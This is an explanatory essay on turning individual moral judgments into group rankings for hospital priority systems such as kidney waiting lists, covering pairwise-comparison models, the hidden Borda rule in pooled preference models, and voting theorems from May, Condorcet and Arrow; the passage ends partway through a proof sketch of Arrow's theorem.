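# Combining Individual Moral Judgments into Group Decisions for Hospital Priority Systems

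## Hospital priority systems and the moral judgments behind them

A priority system is a rule or procedure that ranks patients for a scarce medical resource. Hospitals need one whenever they have fewer donor organs, intensive-care beds or operating slots than patients who would benefit. The ranking depends partly on medical facts, such as blood type or the chance that a transplant will fail, and partly on moral judgments about which facts should count and how heavily. People disagree about these judgments. For example, some would put a parent of young children ahead of a patient with no dependents, while others think hospitals should not consider a patient's family at all.

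Researchers in computer science and philosophy have begun to train AI models that predict how a particular person would judge such cases. To get a ranking from these predictions, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one group ranking or choice.

### Waiting lists, triage and surgery queues

Transplant waiting lists have the most formal rules. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which links transplant hospitals with the organizations that recover organs, writes the allocation policies. Its Board of Directors is now an independent, elected body, according to *A Year in Review* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network. About 100,000 people are on the list at any given time, as ABC News reported in *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), and hospitals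 performed just over 49,000 transplants last year.

Several people make decisions before a patient gets an organ. Each hospital sets its own criteria for joining its list, and most patients never get that far. In a study that HealthDay described in *High Hurdles Thwart Kidney Patients' Pursuit Of Life-Saving Transplants* (2026), only 19% of patients whose doctors referred them for a kidney transplant completed the evaluation. A national computer system then matches each donated organ to listed patients and ranks them by priority. The transplant team that receives an offer must quickly accept it or let it pass to the next candidate. A moral judgment can affect one of these decisions and not another. For example, a hospital may ask for a period of abstinence from alcohol before it lists a patient, but the national ranking does not depend on whether substance abuse caused the disease.

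Federal law sets both medical and moral requirements for allocating organs. The regulation *Allocation of organs*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires "equitable" policies that rest on sound medical judgment and seek the best use of donated organs. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*, a white paper on ranking candidates by a composite score, defines utility as the greatest net benefit to the community and equity as a fair pattern of distributing benefits. The two can conflict, for instance when the sickest patient is also the one least likely to do well. Moral judgments also arise in setting priority classes, such as the one the OPTN (2020) proposed for kidney candidates at imminent risk of death because they cannot accept dialysis. Doctors can establish whether a patient tolerates dialysis, but it is a moral question how many other patients such a candidate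 should move ahead of.

A measurement that looks purely medical can have moral consequences. US transplant programs once estimated kidney function with a race-based equation that delayed when Black patients began to accumulate waiting time. The OPTN ordered a correction in 2023. HealthDay reported in *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years.

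Intensive-care triage, the sorting of patients by priority when demand exceeds capacity, takes place within minutes or hours. Ordinarily, a senior doctor in the unit decides who gets the last bed. For pandemics and disasters, hospitals and public health authorities write protocols in advance, and a protocol may give the decision to a triage officer who is not treating any of the competing patients. The medical part of the decision is forecasting each patient's chance of survival with and without the bed. The people writing the protocol must also decide whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, and whether a nurse who could return to work should go ahead of someone who could not.

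Elective surgery is surgery that a hospital can schedule, such as a hip replacement. The surgeon commonly assigns an urgency category when the patient joins the queue, and the hospital or the health ministry sets a target waiting time for each category. Judging how fast a hip will deteriorate takes medical training, but people without that training can judge whether severe pain should outrank the loss of a job, or whether the person who has waited longest should go next.

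Physicians should explain the allocation policy to the public and to patients who do not get a scarce resource, according to guidance that accompanies the American Medical Association's *Ethical Considerations in the Allocation of Organs and Other Scarce Medical Resources* (1993). This duty favors methods whose reasons a doctor can state in ordinary words.

### The case for asking the public

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a kidney transplant surgeon's account of a decision he had to make at 3 a.m. Someone had woken him to say that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy and had no time to review charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

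The story fits the American system imperfectly, since the national match normally selects the patient, and the surgeon accepts or declines. But centers sometimes choose among their own patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Transplantation*, the UK policy for kidneys from deceased donors, lets a center give a kidney to any patient on its local list if the donor's tissue type is unknown when the kidney is offered.

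A hospital ethics committee has more time than the surgeon, though often not much more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that committee members rarely read all the information carefully and may listen to some colleagues more than to others whose views are equally valid. Groupthink is another risk. A committee of experts also often holds different values from the community the hospital serves.

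Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give both fairness and practical reasons for consulting the public as well as experts. The public's moral concerns may be valid even where they differ from the experts', and the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented. The payment argument applies only to public hospitals, and it does not settle how much say the public should have. In practical terms, a hospital that ignores public values invites misunderstanding and may lose support, while patients who take part in planning can point out problems that administrators have missed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not think the public is always right. They propose asking people what they think and then correcting the answers for errors that those people would themselves recognize.

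The approach called artificial improved democracy is a middle way between two older approaches to programming morality. In the top-down approach, a programmer installs general principles and has to choose whose to use. In the bottom-up approach, a learning system finds its own patterns in many moral judgments, which requires enormous amounts of data and yields predictions without recognizable reasons. Artificial improved democracy starts with features of patients that people themselves name as relevant, then uses machine learning to work out how each person combines them.

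Researchers begin with open-ended surveys that ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should influence who gets a kidney and which should not. They then edit the answers, merging duplicates, clarifying vague wording and adding features from the ethics literature that respondents may have overlooked. Because editors can introduce their own biases, a new group of respondents checks the edited list, several times if necessary. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success as relevant, and the vast majority ruled out race, religion and wealth. Respondents disagreed about mental health, criminal record and number of dependents.

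### From pairwise comparisons to an individual model

A list of relevant features does not settle a case in which the features favor different patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that people are worse at stating how much weight each feature deserves than at naming the features. So instead of asking for weights directly, the researchers use pairwise comparisons, in which people choose which of two patients should come first.

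Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give an example with two patients. Patient A is 34, has two dependents and has a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. Age and dependents favor A, while drinking history favors B.

An individual model is fitted to one person's answers and predicts which patient that person would put first. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. Suppose one respondent's earlier answers imply the weights below (invented for illustration).

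| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | Points for A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34 | 46 | +0.1 per year younger | 12 × 0.1 = +1.2 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | +0.8 per dependent | 1 × 0.8 = +0.8 |
| Drinks a day | 3 | 0 | −0.9 per drink | 3 × −0.9 = −2.7 |
| Total | | | | −0.7 |

The total is negative, so the model predicts that this respondent would give the kidney to Patient B. A second respondent might share the weights for age and dependents but subtract only 0.5 per drink. Her total would be 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = +0.5, so she would choose Patient A. The choice switches to Patient B when the penalty exceeds 2.0 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 points per drink. Two people can therefore agree on which features matter and in which direction, but choose different patients because they weigh one feature differently.

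After the respondent has judged many pairs, a computer searches for the weights that make her choices most probable, then tests them on pairs it did not use in the search. The method uses probabilities because people may judge the same pair differently on different days. A common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a positive strength and predicts that A will be chosen over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, include Bradley–Terry scores from a survey about kidney patients. If strength is the exponential of the weighted sum, a gap of −0.7 means that the first respondent would choose Patient A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7), about 33%.

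The research team also let people on its survey website flip a coin between the two patients. Choosing the coin flip shows that the difference between the patients is too small for the respondent to care about, which a forced choice would hide.

The number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of features. With three features, each favoring one patient or the other, there are three distinct conflicts, since any one feature can oppose the other two. With n features there are 2^(n−1) − 1 conflicts, which is 511 for ten features and more than half a million for twenty, even before varying the size of the differences. Researchers therefore ask only about the conflicts they expect to be most informative, and infer the answers to the rest.

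A weighted sum is also too simple, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue, because fault and dependents can't be added and subtracted like kilograms. Many people would count five children in a patient's favor, but not if the patient had been convicted of child abuse. A patient's short time on the waiting list may matter less if others with equally urgent needs have waited longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. A modeler can add terms for such interactions, but each respondent must then answer more questions, and the formula becomes harder to explain to patients who receive lower priority.

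### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

So far, the model predicts what a person would say, including any mistakes. The "improved" part of artificial improved democracy is meant to predict what the same person would say if she were informed, rational and impartial. It draws on Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

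To estimate the effect of ignorance, researchers would give respondents different amounts of information, from none to a great deal, and measure how much their judgments change. To test for confusion, they would show pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a feature sways someone only when the patients differ in many features, overload may explain its influence. To address bias, the researchers would hide the features that respondents themselves reject as grounds for choice. Hiding race is not enough if the model still has access to postal codes, which correlate with race, so they would also compare how often Black and white patients who are otherwise alike receive the kidney. This comparison requires data on race, which the model must not use to rank patients.

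This is the least tested part of the proposal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their experimental suggestions rough and say they have not tried all of them. They also concede that confusion can be hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context. This difficulty seems serious, because whoever makes that distinction decides which of a respondent's judgments the computer overrides.

The surgeon at 3 a.m. would get a second opinion from a corrected model of his own judgments. If the model's answer matches his, he can be more confident, and if it doesn't, he has reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. Critics worry that doctors who rely on such a tool will lose their skill at moral judgment and fail to notice the tool's mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider these dangers overblown but offer no evidence for this.

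### What "the group's judgment" can mean

A model of a hospital or a community needs an aggregation rule, unlike a model of one surgeon. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested letting models of many people's moral values vote over the alternatives, an idea computer scientists now call virtual democracy. They also mentioned using only the values everyone shares, or adopting the values of a particular person or group.

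These options can pick different patients. For example, five people might all use the table's weights for age and dependents, but three subtract 0.9 per drink and two give alcohol no weight. In a majority vote among the five models, Patient B wins three to two. If the system keeps only the considerations that all five people accept, it ignores alcohol and Patient A wins by 2.0 points. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg bring up aggregation mainly as a way to compare groups such as Americans and Britons. They say that there are several competing methods and that it is unclear which is best.

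Conitzer and colleagues hoped that a combined model might be morally better than any individual, because mistakes that differ from person to person would cancel out. But a prejudice that most of the voters share will still affect the result.

The phrase "the group's judgment" is ambiguous, and arguments about these systems go wrong when people shift from one sense to another. It can mean the result of applying a rule to the members' separate views. The three-to-two vote for Patient B is a group judgment in that sense, even if the five people have never met one another.

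A group's judgment can also mean what its members would say after they had met and talked. Suppose that the five sit on an ethics committee and one of them knows that Patient A stopped drinking two years ago. Two others might change their minds on hearing this, and the committee would then choose A. To predict that outcome, a model would need to capture how people persuade one another, and the answers people give alone at a screen do not show this. Correcting each person's model for ignorance supplies missing facts, as a good meeting does, but it does not account for the effect of hearing other members' arguments. Real meetings also have the faults that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list, so the judgment after discussion is not necessarily better.

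The phrase can also mean what the group ought to decide. A vote count or a transcript can't settle that, because even a unanimous committee can be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they are not trying to build an AI that tells people what is "really and truly moral". In their view, the judgments of informed and impartial people are evidence about the right answer but might be mistaken in some cases, and the doctor still has to decide.

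## Why an aggregation rule must be fixed before AI can predict a group's judgment

If "the group's judgment" means the result of applying a rule to people's individual judgments, nobody can predict it without knowing the rule. The same individual judgments can give different results under different aggregation rules. Until someone picks a rule, there is no correct result to compare a prediction with, so its accuracy is undefined.

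Researchers test a model of a single respondent by checking its predictions against her answers to comparisons they held back. A community has no answers of its own until a rule is chosen for combining its members' answers. Without that rule, a programmer with a perfect model of every resident still could not tell whether a claim of "90% accuracy" about the community is true.

Researchers can collect comparisons and fit individual models while the hospital board is still debating the aggregation rule, but they need the rule once they want to test or use a group prediction. It must also specify whose judgments count, as well as how to combine them. Conitzer and two coauthors asked both questions in a 2017 workshop paper: "Whose preferences should count and what should be the voting rule used?"

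### One hundred people and three patients

An invented example supports the second step by showing that individual judgments alone don't settle the group's judgment. Suppose 100 people rank patients A, B and C for one kidney. Forty rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. This set of rankings is the profile. The table shows the results of applying four rules to it, first with each person counted once and then with the first 40 people counted double.

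| Rule | How it works | Winner, equal weights | Winner, first 40 counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first places | The patient whom the most people rank first wins | A (40, against 35 for C and 25 for B) | A (80 of 140) |
| Elimination with a runoff | The patient with the fewest first places drops out, and a majority chooses between the other two | C (60 to 40 over A) | A (80 to 60 over C) |
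| Pairwise majority | One patient goes above another when more people prefer that order than the reverse | B (60 to 40 over A, 65 to 35 over C) | A (80 to 60 over both) |
| Borda count | A patient gets one point for each patient ranked below, added up over all people | B (125 points, against 95 for C and 80 for A) | B (165 points, against 160 for A and 95 for C) |

With equal weights, each patient wins under at least one rule, and each has a reasonable claim. A has the most first-choice votes, though 60 people rank A last. C would beat A in a head-to-head vote. B is the first choice of only 25 people, but nobody ranks B last. For a waiting list the whole order matters, and the rules differ even more on that. Ordering by first-choice votes gives A, C, B, while pairwise majority and Borda both give B, C, A.

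If the programmer's system outputs B, it is right under two of the rules and wrong under the other two. More data about the 100 people would not help, since the example assumes that their rankings are fully known.

The last column shows why the rule must also specify weights. If the first 40 people were clinicians, a hospital might give each of them double weight. The pairwise majority result then changes from B to A, while Borda still ranks B first by five points. A team that tested the two rules only with equal weights could have concluded that the choice between them made no difference.

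### The hidden rule in a pooled model

Many AI developers put everyone's pairwise comparisons into one dataset, drop the names, and fit a single model that gives each option one score, instead of building a model of each person. Companies train chatbots this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers and a scoring model learns which answers they prefer. A hospital could do the same with comparisons of patients. The model would have to turn conflicting comparisons into one order, as a vote does, though nobody involved would think of it as voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that every training objective of this kind "implicitly defines a collective decision rule".

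Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which is therefore its aggregation rule. The mathematics predates RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces its central equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

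The proof rests on how the model fits its scores. Write r(y) for the score of patient y, P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t), the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of t. At the best fit, the following holds for every patient y:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y, z)

The left side is the share of wins the model expects for y, and the right side is y's actual share. A higher score means more expected wins, so the patient with more actual wins must get the higher score. If people compare every pair, a patient's wins equal that patient's Borda points.

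In the doubled group, 140 votes on each of three pairs give 420 answers, of which A wins 160, B wins 165 and C wins 95. A pooled model fitted to these answers scores B slightly above A and predicts that a random voter would choose B over A with probability 51%, but 57% of the votes on that pair went to A. The model gives each option only one score, so B's large lead over C also raises its predicted chance of beating A.

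Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score, independently of the others. Real projects rarely meet all of these conditions, and the aggregation rule can change when they don't.

The choice of pairs affects the result because, in Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, a patient's Borda score depends on which opponents the dataset contains. The designer of the survey for the doubled group might draw both patients in each question at random, but draw C less often than the others. Once C makes up less than two-sevenths of the draws, the pooled model puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind. Including many near-copies of one patient has the opposite effect, because that type of patient then appears more often as an opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that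 gives less weight to crowded groups of similar options, but someone then has to decide when two patients count as similar.

Developers often clean the data before training by replacing the split answers on each pair with the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the hidden rule into Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the doubled group, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A ranks first after cleaning, although B ranks first in the raw data. An engineer trying to remove noise could make this change without knowing that it affects who gets the kidney.

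The condition that each option's score can be set freely is probably the one that fails most often in medicine. A patient model normally computes scores from features such as age and waiting time, so that it can rank patients it has never seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that a pooled model that scores options by a weighted sum of features can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the reverse. None of the four rules in the table would put the unanimously rejected option first.

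Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example of one person and a cap on the total size of the weights. In a hospital version of the example, she cares mostly about waiting time and a little about age, but the comparisons in the data mainly involve large differences in age. The fitted model therefore puts most of its limited weight on age and misjudges a pair in which one patient is slightly older and has waited slightly longer. With several people, disagreement can limit the weights in much the same way, even without a cap.

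More complicated scoring models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also proved that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealized dataset where comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences are equally large, though pairwise majority can fail even there. The counterexamples use carefully placed options, so they show that failures are possible but not how often a hospital would encounter one.

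Pooled training works well in practice despite its theoretical failures, and Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) set out to reconcile the two in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They studied the case in which one annotator labels each comparison. That annotator's answer is then the majority on the pair, so counting wins and counting majority contests give the same result. But both counts describe the labels, which may not reflect the group. B beats both rivals in the full group, but if one random member of the original 100 answered each of the three questions, B would win both of its contests with a probability of only 0.60 × 0.65, or 39%.

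Experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues also provide some evidence. They used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, then tested scoring models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of the prompts, a model trained on the helpfulness judgments for 52.4%, and a model trained on both for 25.1%, a compromise nobody had chosen. Other ways of mixing the two standards could also produce an intermediate result, so this is not specific evidence for the Borda count. A simulation in the same paper tested the link to Borda more directly. Its learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from average utility.

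Dropping the names also rules out some aggregation rules. Suppose half of a group ranks the patients A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, so the pooled data are identical. But half of the first group puts A first, and nobody in the second group does. A hospital that later wanted to count first places could not recover them from its pooled records.

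The AI also could not work out which patient would bring the greatest total benefit, because a comparison does not show how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so a chatbot trained on pooled preferences hides information that a minority badly needs.

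Recording who gave which answer leaves the choice of aggregation rule open. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that gives each annotator a separate model and then applies a voting rule that its designers choose openly. The models share a set of components, so the system needs only a few comparisons to fit a new person. This approach is close to virtual democracy. It weakens the practical case for pooling answers, which is that individual models need too many answers from each respondent.

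### Learning the rule from past decisions

A hospital might reply that it already has an unwritten rule. Its ethics committee has decided hundreds of cases, and a computer could learn from them how the committee turns its members' views into decisions.

Several rules can fit the same record of decisions. With only two patients, all four rules in the table reduce to a majority vote, so even a thousand two-patient decisions would not distinguish between them. If the record showed that B got the kidney in the 100-person case, that would rule out the most-first-places rule and the runoff, but not pairwise majority or Borda. Distinguishing between those two would require a case like the doubled group. The hospital would also need to have kept every member's ranking, not only the name of the chosen patient.

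Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues (2009), in *The learnability of voting rules*, studied a more favorable situation, in which a designer has a rule in mind and names the winner of each sample profile. An algorithm then searches for a rule that gives the same winners. This works well for rules that award points by position, such as Borda or choosing the option with the most first places. The number of examples needed for these rules grows roughly in line with the number of options. For voting trees, in which options meet in a series of knockout contests, the number can grow exponentially, although small trees are manageable.

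These results depend on two assumptions. Someone must first specify the family the rule belongs to, and the learned rule only has to agree with the true one on the kinds of profiles in the sample. A rule learned from years of easy cases could therefore pass every test and still give the wrong result in a hard case. The choice of family also matters a great deal. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with many voters and options, most conceivable rules agree with no member of families like these on much more than half of all profiles. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) extends the approach to elections with several winners. If the true rule lies outside the assumed family, its method finds only the best approximation within that family.

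Even if an AI learned an aggregation rule from a perfect record of past decisions, the hospital would still have to adopt that rule before it could call a prediction correct. The hospital might not want to adopt it if, for example, the committee used to defer to its most senior surgeon, because an accurate model would then give that surgeon's ranking extra weight.

### When the rules agree

The other reply is that the choice of rule may not matter if all plausible rules give the same answer. This is sometimes true. If everyone puts the same patient first, that patient wins under all four rules, however people rank the others. It is harder to get the same full ranking from all four rules. When everyone has the same ranking, pairwise majority and Borda reproduce it, but the other two rules determine only the winner, because no other patient has any first-place rankings. With only two patients,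 all four rules give the same result, provided that they use the same weights and treat ties in the same way.

Even without unanimity, the rules all choose the same patient if a large enough majority ranks that patient first. For the first three rules in the table, more than half of the people is enough. With m patients, the Borda count is certain to choose the majority's favorite only if more than (m − 1) ÷ m of the people rank that patient first, which is two-thirds for three patients and 90% for ten. Agreement among the rules therefore becomes harder to guarantee as the list of patients gets longer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three out of five people rank blue first among three colors, but red wins the Borda count by seven points to six.

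Different voting rules can also converge on the same ranking when people disagree only by mistake. Suppose there is one correct ranking and each person reports it with random errors. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) showed that, for certain kinds of error, families of voting rules recover the correct ranking as the number of voters grows. With fewer voters, the choice of rule still matters. Choosing a statistical model of the errors also determines the rule. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) points out that each assumption about the errors leads to its own best estimate of the truth, and that the formula for this estimate is itself a voting rule.

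Conitzer's slides include a model in which each person holds a noisy version of a single "correct" concept. That seems reasonable for predicting which patient is more likely to survive surgery. It is much harder to defend for deciding whether dependents or a criminal record should count, which the kidney survey's respondents disagreed about. Someone who thinks a patient's children are irrelevant has different values from someone who thinks they matter, rather than a mistaken view of a value they share.

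Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related condition for pooled models, which rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average view are distributed the same way for every option and are independent from one option to the next. A feature that divides people sharply, such as past drinking, breaks this condition because opinions about heavy drinkers will vary more than opinions about other patients.

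A hospital that has a model of each person's judgment can run several aggregation rules on each case to check whether they agree. When all the rules give the same patient priority, the staff can report that result without choosing among them. The staff would still need to decide beforehand which rules to run and what to do when the results differ.

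## Majority rule and other ways of combining rankings

The case for a majority vote is strong when only two patients compete for a kidney. With three or more patients, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking, and every rule that fixes this problem has its own defects. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into collective ones, shows which of these defects a hospital can avoid and which it has to choose among.

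### Two patients

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only aggregation rule for two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states them for any pair of options. For two patients, they amount to this:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
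- Neutrality: if everyone switched their vote to the other patient, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if someone switches to Patient A, this never hurts A, and it breaks a tie in A's favor.

To prove this, suppose five people vote and some rule lets a patient win or tie with two votes against three. By anonymity and neutrality, this holds for either patient and any two supporters. If A has two votes and one more person switches to A, positive responsiveness requires A to win. But B now has two votes, so B must win or tie, which contradicts A's win. The same argument shows that no other minority can win or tie, and when the votes split equally, neutrality requires a tie.

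A hospital might have good reasons to reject one of the conditions. For example, it could count clinicians' votes twice, which violates anonymity, or keep the patient who has waited longest in first place unless two-thirds of the voters object, which violates neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a presumption like the second can be justified, and compares it to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. May's theorem is still useful because anyone who prefers a different rule for two patients can say exactly which condition they are giving up.

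### Majorities and correct answers

Another defense of majority rule is that large groups are good at finding the truth. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the argument in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) restates it in modern terms. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and each person answers independently, with the same probability, above one-half, of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of people (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

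For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three people is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the theorem's "main metaphysical assumption". This assumption suits survival forecasts better than disputes over whether dependents should count. Someone who believes such disputes have a correct answer would also need evidence that most people are more likely than not to find it, and there is no independent record of correct answers to check their judgments against.

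Votes may not be independent even on medical questions. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that a panel of doctors predicts each patient's survival from a single scan, and that 10% of scans are misleading. Each doctor is right 80% of the time when the scan is accurate and 30% of the time when it is misleading, or 75% of the time overall. As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right when the scan is accurate and wrong when it is misleading, so the panel's accuracy approaches 90% rather than 100%.

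The example illustrates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The doctors' errors are independent only among cases with the same scan, and when that scan is misleading, the doctors are usually wrong. A widely shared prejudice has the same effect. Therefore, unless people make their moral mistakes independently, the theorem doesn't support the hope that those mistakes will cancel out.

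May's theorem doesn't depend on any of this, since it concerns fair treatment of voters and options. It is the better argument for majority rule in moral disagreements about two patients.

### Three patients and a cycle

The obvious way to extend majority rule to a longer list is pairwise majority. Suppose a third of the group cares most about urgency and ranks the patients A, B, C. Another third cares most about waiting time and ranks them B, C, A. The rest care most about the chance of success and rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the group then put A above B, two-thirds put B above C, and two-thirds put C above A.

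This is a Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences taken together are not. No patient beats every other patient by pairwise majority, so there is no Condorcet winner.

A cycle can't order a waiting list, because a cycle has no top. Whichever patient gets the kidney, two-thirds of the group would have preferred to give it to the same other patient. The hospital could hold the votes one after another, with each winner facing the next patient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the outcome would then depend on the order of the votes. If the staff compare A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, A gets the kidney, and if they start with A and C, B does. So whoever sets the order chooses the patient, and on a computer the order might depend on which records someone entered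 first.

How often a hospital would meet a cycle is hard to estimate. With three people and three patients, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce one, or about 6%. The proportion rises with the number of people and patients. But this calculation treats every profile as equally likely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. People who mostly agree that urgent cases come first will seldom produce a cycle that includes both an urgent patient and a stable one. On a long list, cycles are more likely among patients whose claims are close. Such a cycle is harmless if the hospital has only one kidney to allocate and there is a clear winner outside the cycle.

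### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Three well-known rules always turn a profile into a list, sometimes with ties. A cycle among groups of unequal size shows how they differ. Suppose eight of 20 people rank the patients A, B, C; seven rank them B, C, A; and five rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 13 to 7, B beats C by 15 to 5, and C beats A by 12 to 8.

The Borda count gives a patient one point for each patient ranked below them. A gets two points from each of the first eight people and one from each of the last five, for a total of 21. B gets 8 + 14 = 22, and C gets 7 + 10 = 17, so the order is B, A, C. The Borda count can't produce a cycle because it ranks patients by their total points.

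Copeland's rule ranks patients by how many pairwise contests they win, counting a tie as half a win. Each of the three patients wins once, so the rule ranks them equally. This avoids the cycle and is fair to the patients, but it does not help the hospital choose between them.

Kemeny's rule gives every possible order of the patients a score. The score is the number of people who agree with the order on each pair of patients, added up over all the pairs. The order with the highest score wins. The order A, B, C scores 36, because 13 people prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C, and 8 prefer A to C.

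| Possible order | People who agree on each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 13 + 15 + 8 | 36 |
| B, C, A | 15 + 12 + 7 | 34 |
| C, A, B | 12 + 13 + 5 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 7 + 8 + 15 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 8 + 5 + 13 | 26 |
| C, B, A | 5 + 7 + 12 | 24 |

Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first. It breaks the cycle by overriding the narrowest of the three majorities, the 12 people who put C above A. But the number of possible orders grows very quickly, from six for three patients to about 3.6 million for ten and more than two quintillion for 20. A long list therefore needs software that can find the best order without checking them all.

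If the three blocs are exactly equal in size, none of the rules can choose a winner. Borda and Copeland both give a three-way tie, and under Kemeny the three blocs' own rankings tie for first. No rule that treats all people alike and all patients alike could break the tie, because the three patients are in identical positions. The hospital would have to decide by something outside the profile, such as a lottery.

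Even without a cycle, the rules can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. C is the Condorcet winner, and both Copeland and Kemeny always put a Condorcet winner first. But B wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. B loses to C by only one vote, matches C's 13 to 8 win over A, and beats D by 21 to 0. Copeland's rule counts only how many contests a candidate wins, while Borda also takes account of the margins.

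Theorists still disagree about which candidate should win. B's supporters can say that a one-vote defeat is a poor reason to ignore unanimous support over D. But B's advantage comes entirely from beating D, who has no serious claim to win. If D withdraws, C leads B by 24 points to 23.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all of these problems. He wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and proved, in work published in 1951, that no rule meets them all when there are more than two options. In waiting-list terms, the conditions are:

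- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings, however much people disagree.
- Ordering: the result is a complete list, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone puts one patient above another, so does the list.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two patients on the list depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of the other patients.
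- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference between two patients always prevails, regardless of what everyone else thinks.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except ordering. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny meet every condition except independence.

A standard proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if the list must put one patient above another whenever all the group's members do. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that every decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

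We can find the smaller group by splitting a decisive group into two parts. Suppose the people in one part rank the patients A, B, C, those in the other part rank them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. These are the same three rankings that produced the cycle. Everyone in the decisive group puts B above C, so B must be above C on the list. If A is also above C on the list, the people who ranked A, B, C have prevailed over everyone else, because nobody else puts A above C. If not, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must be above A, so the people who ranked B, C, A have prevailed over everyone else.

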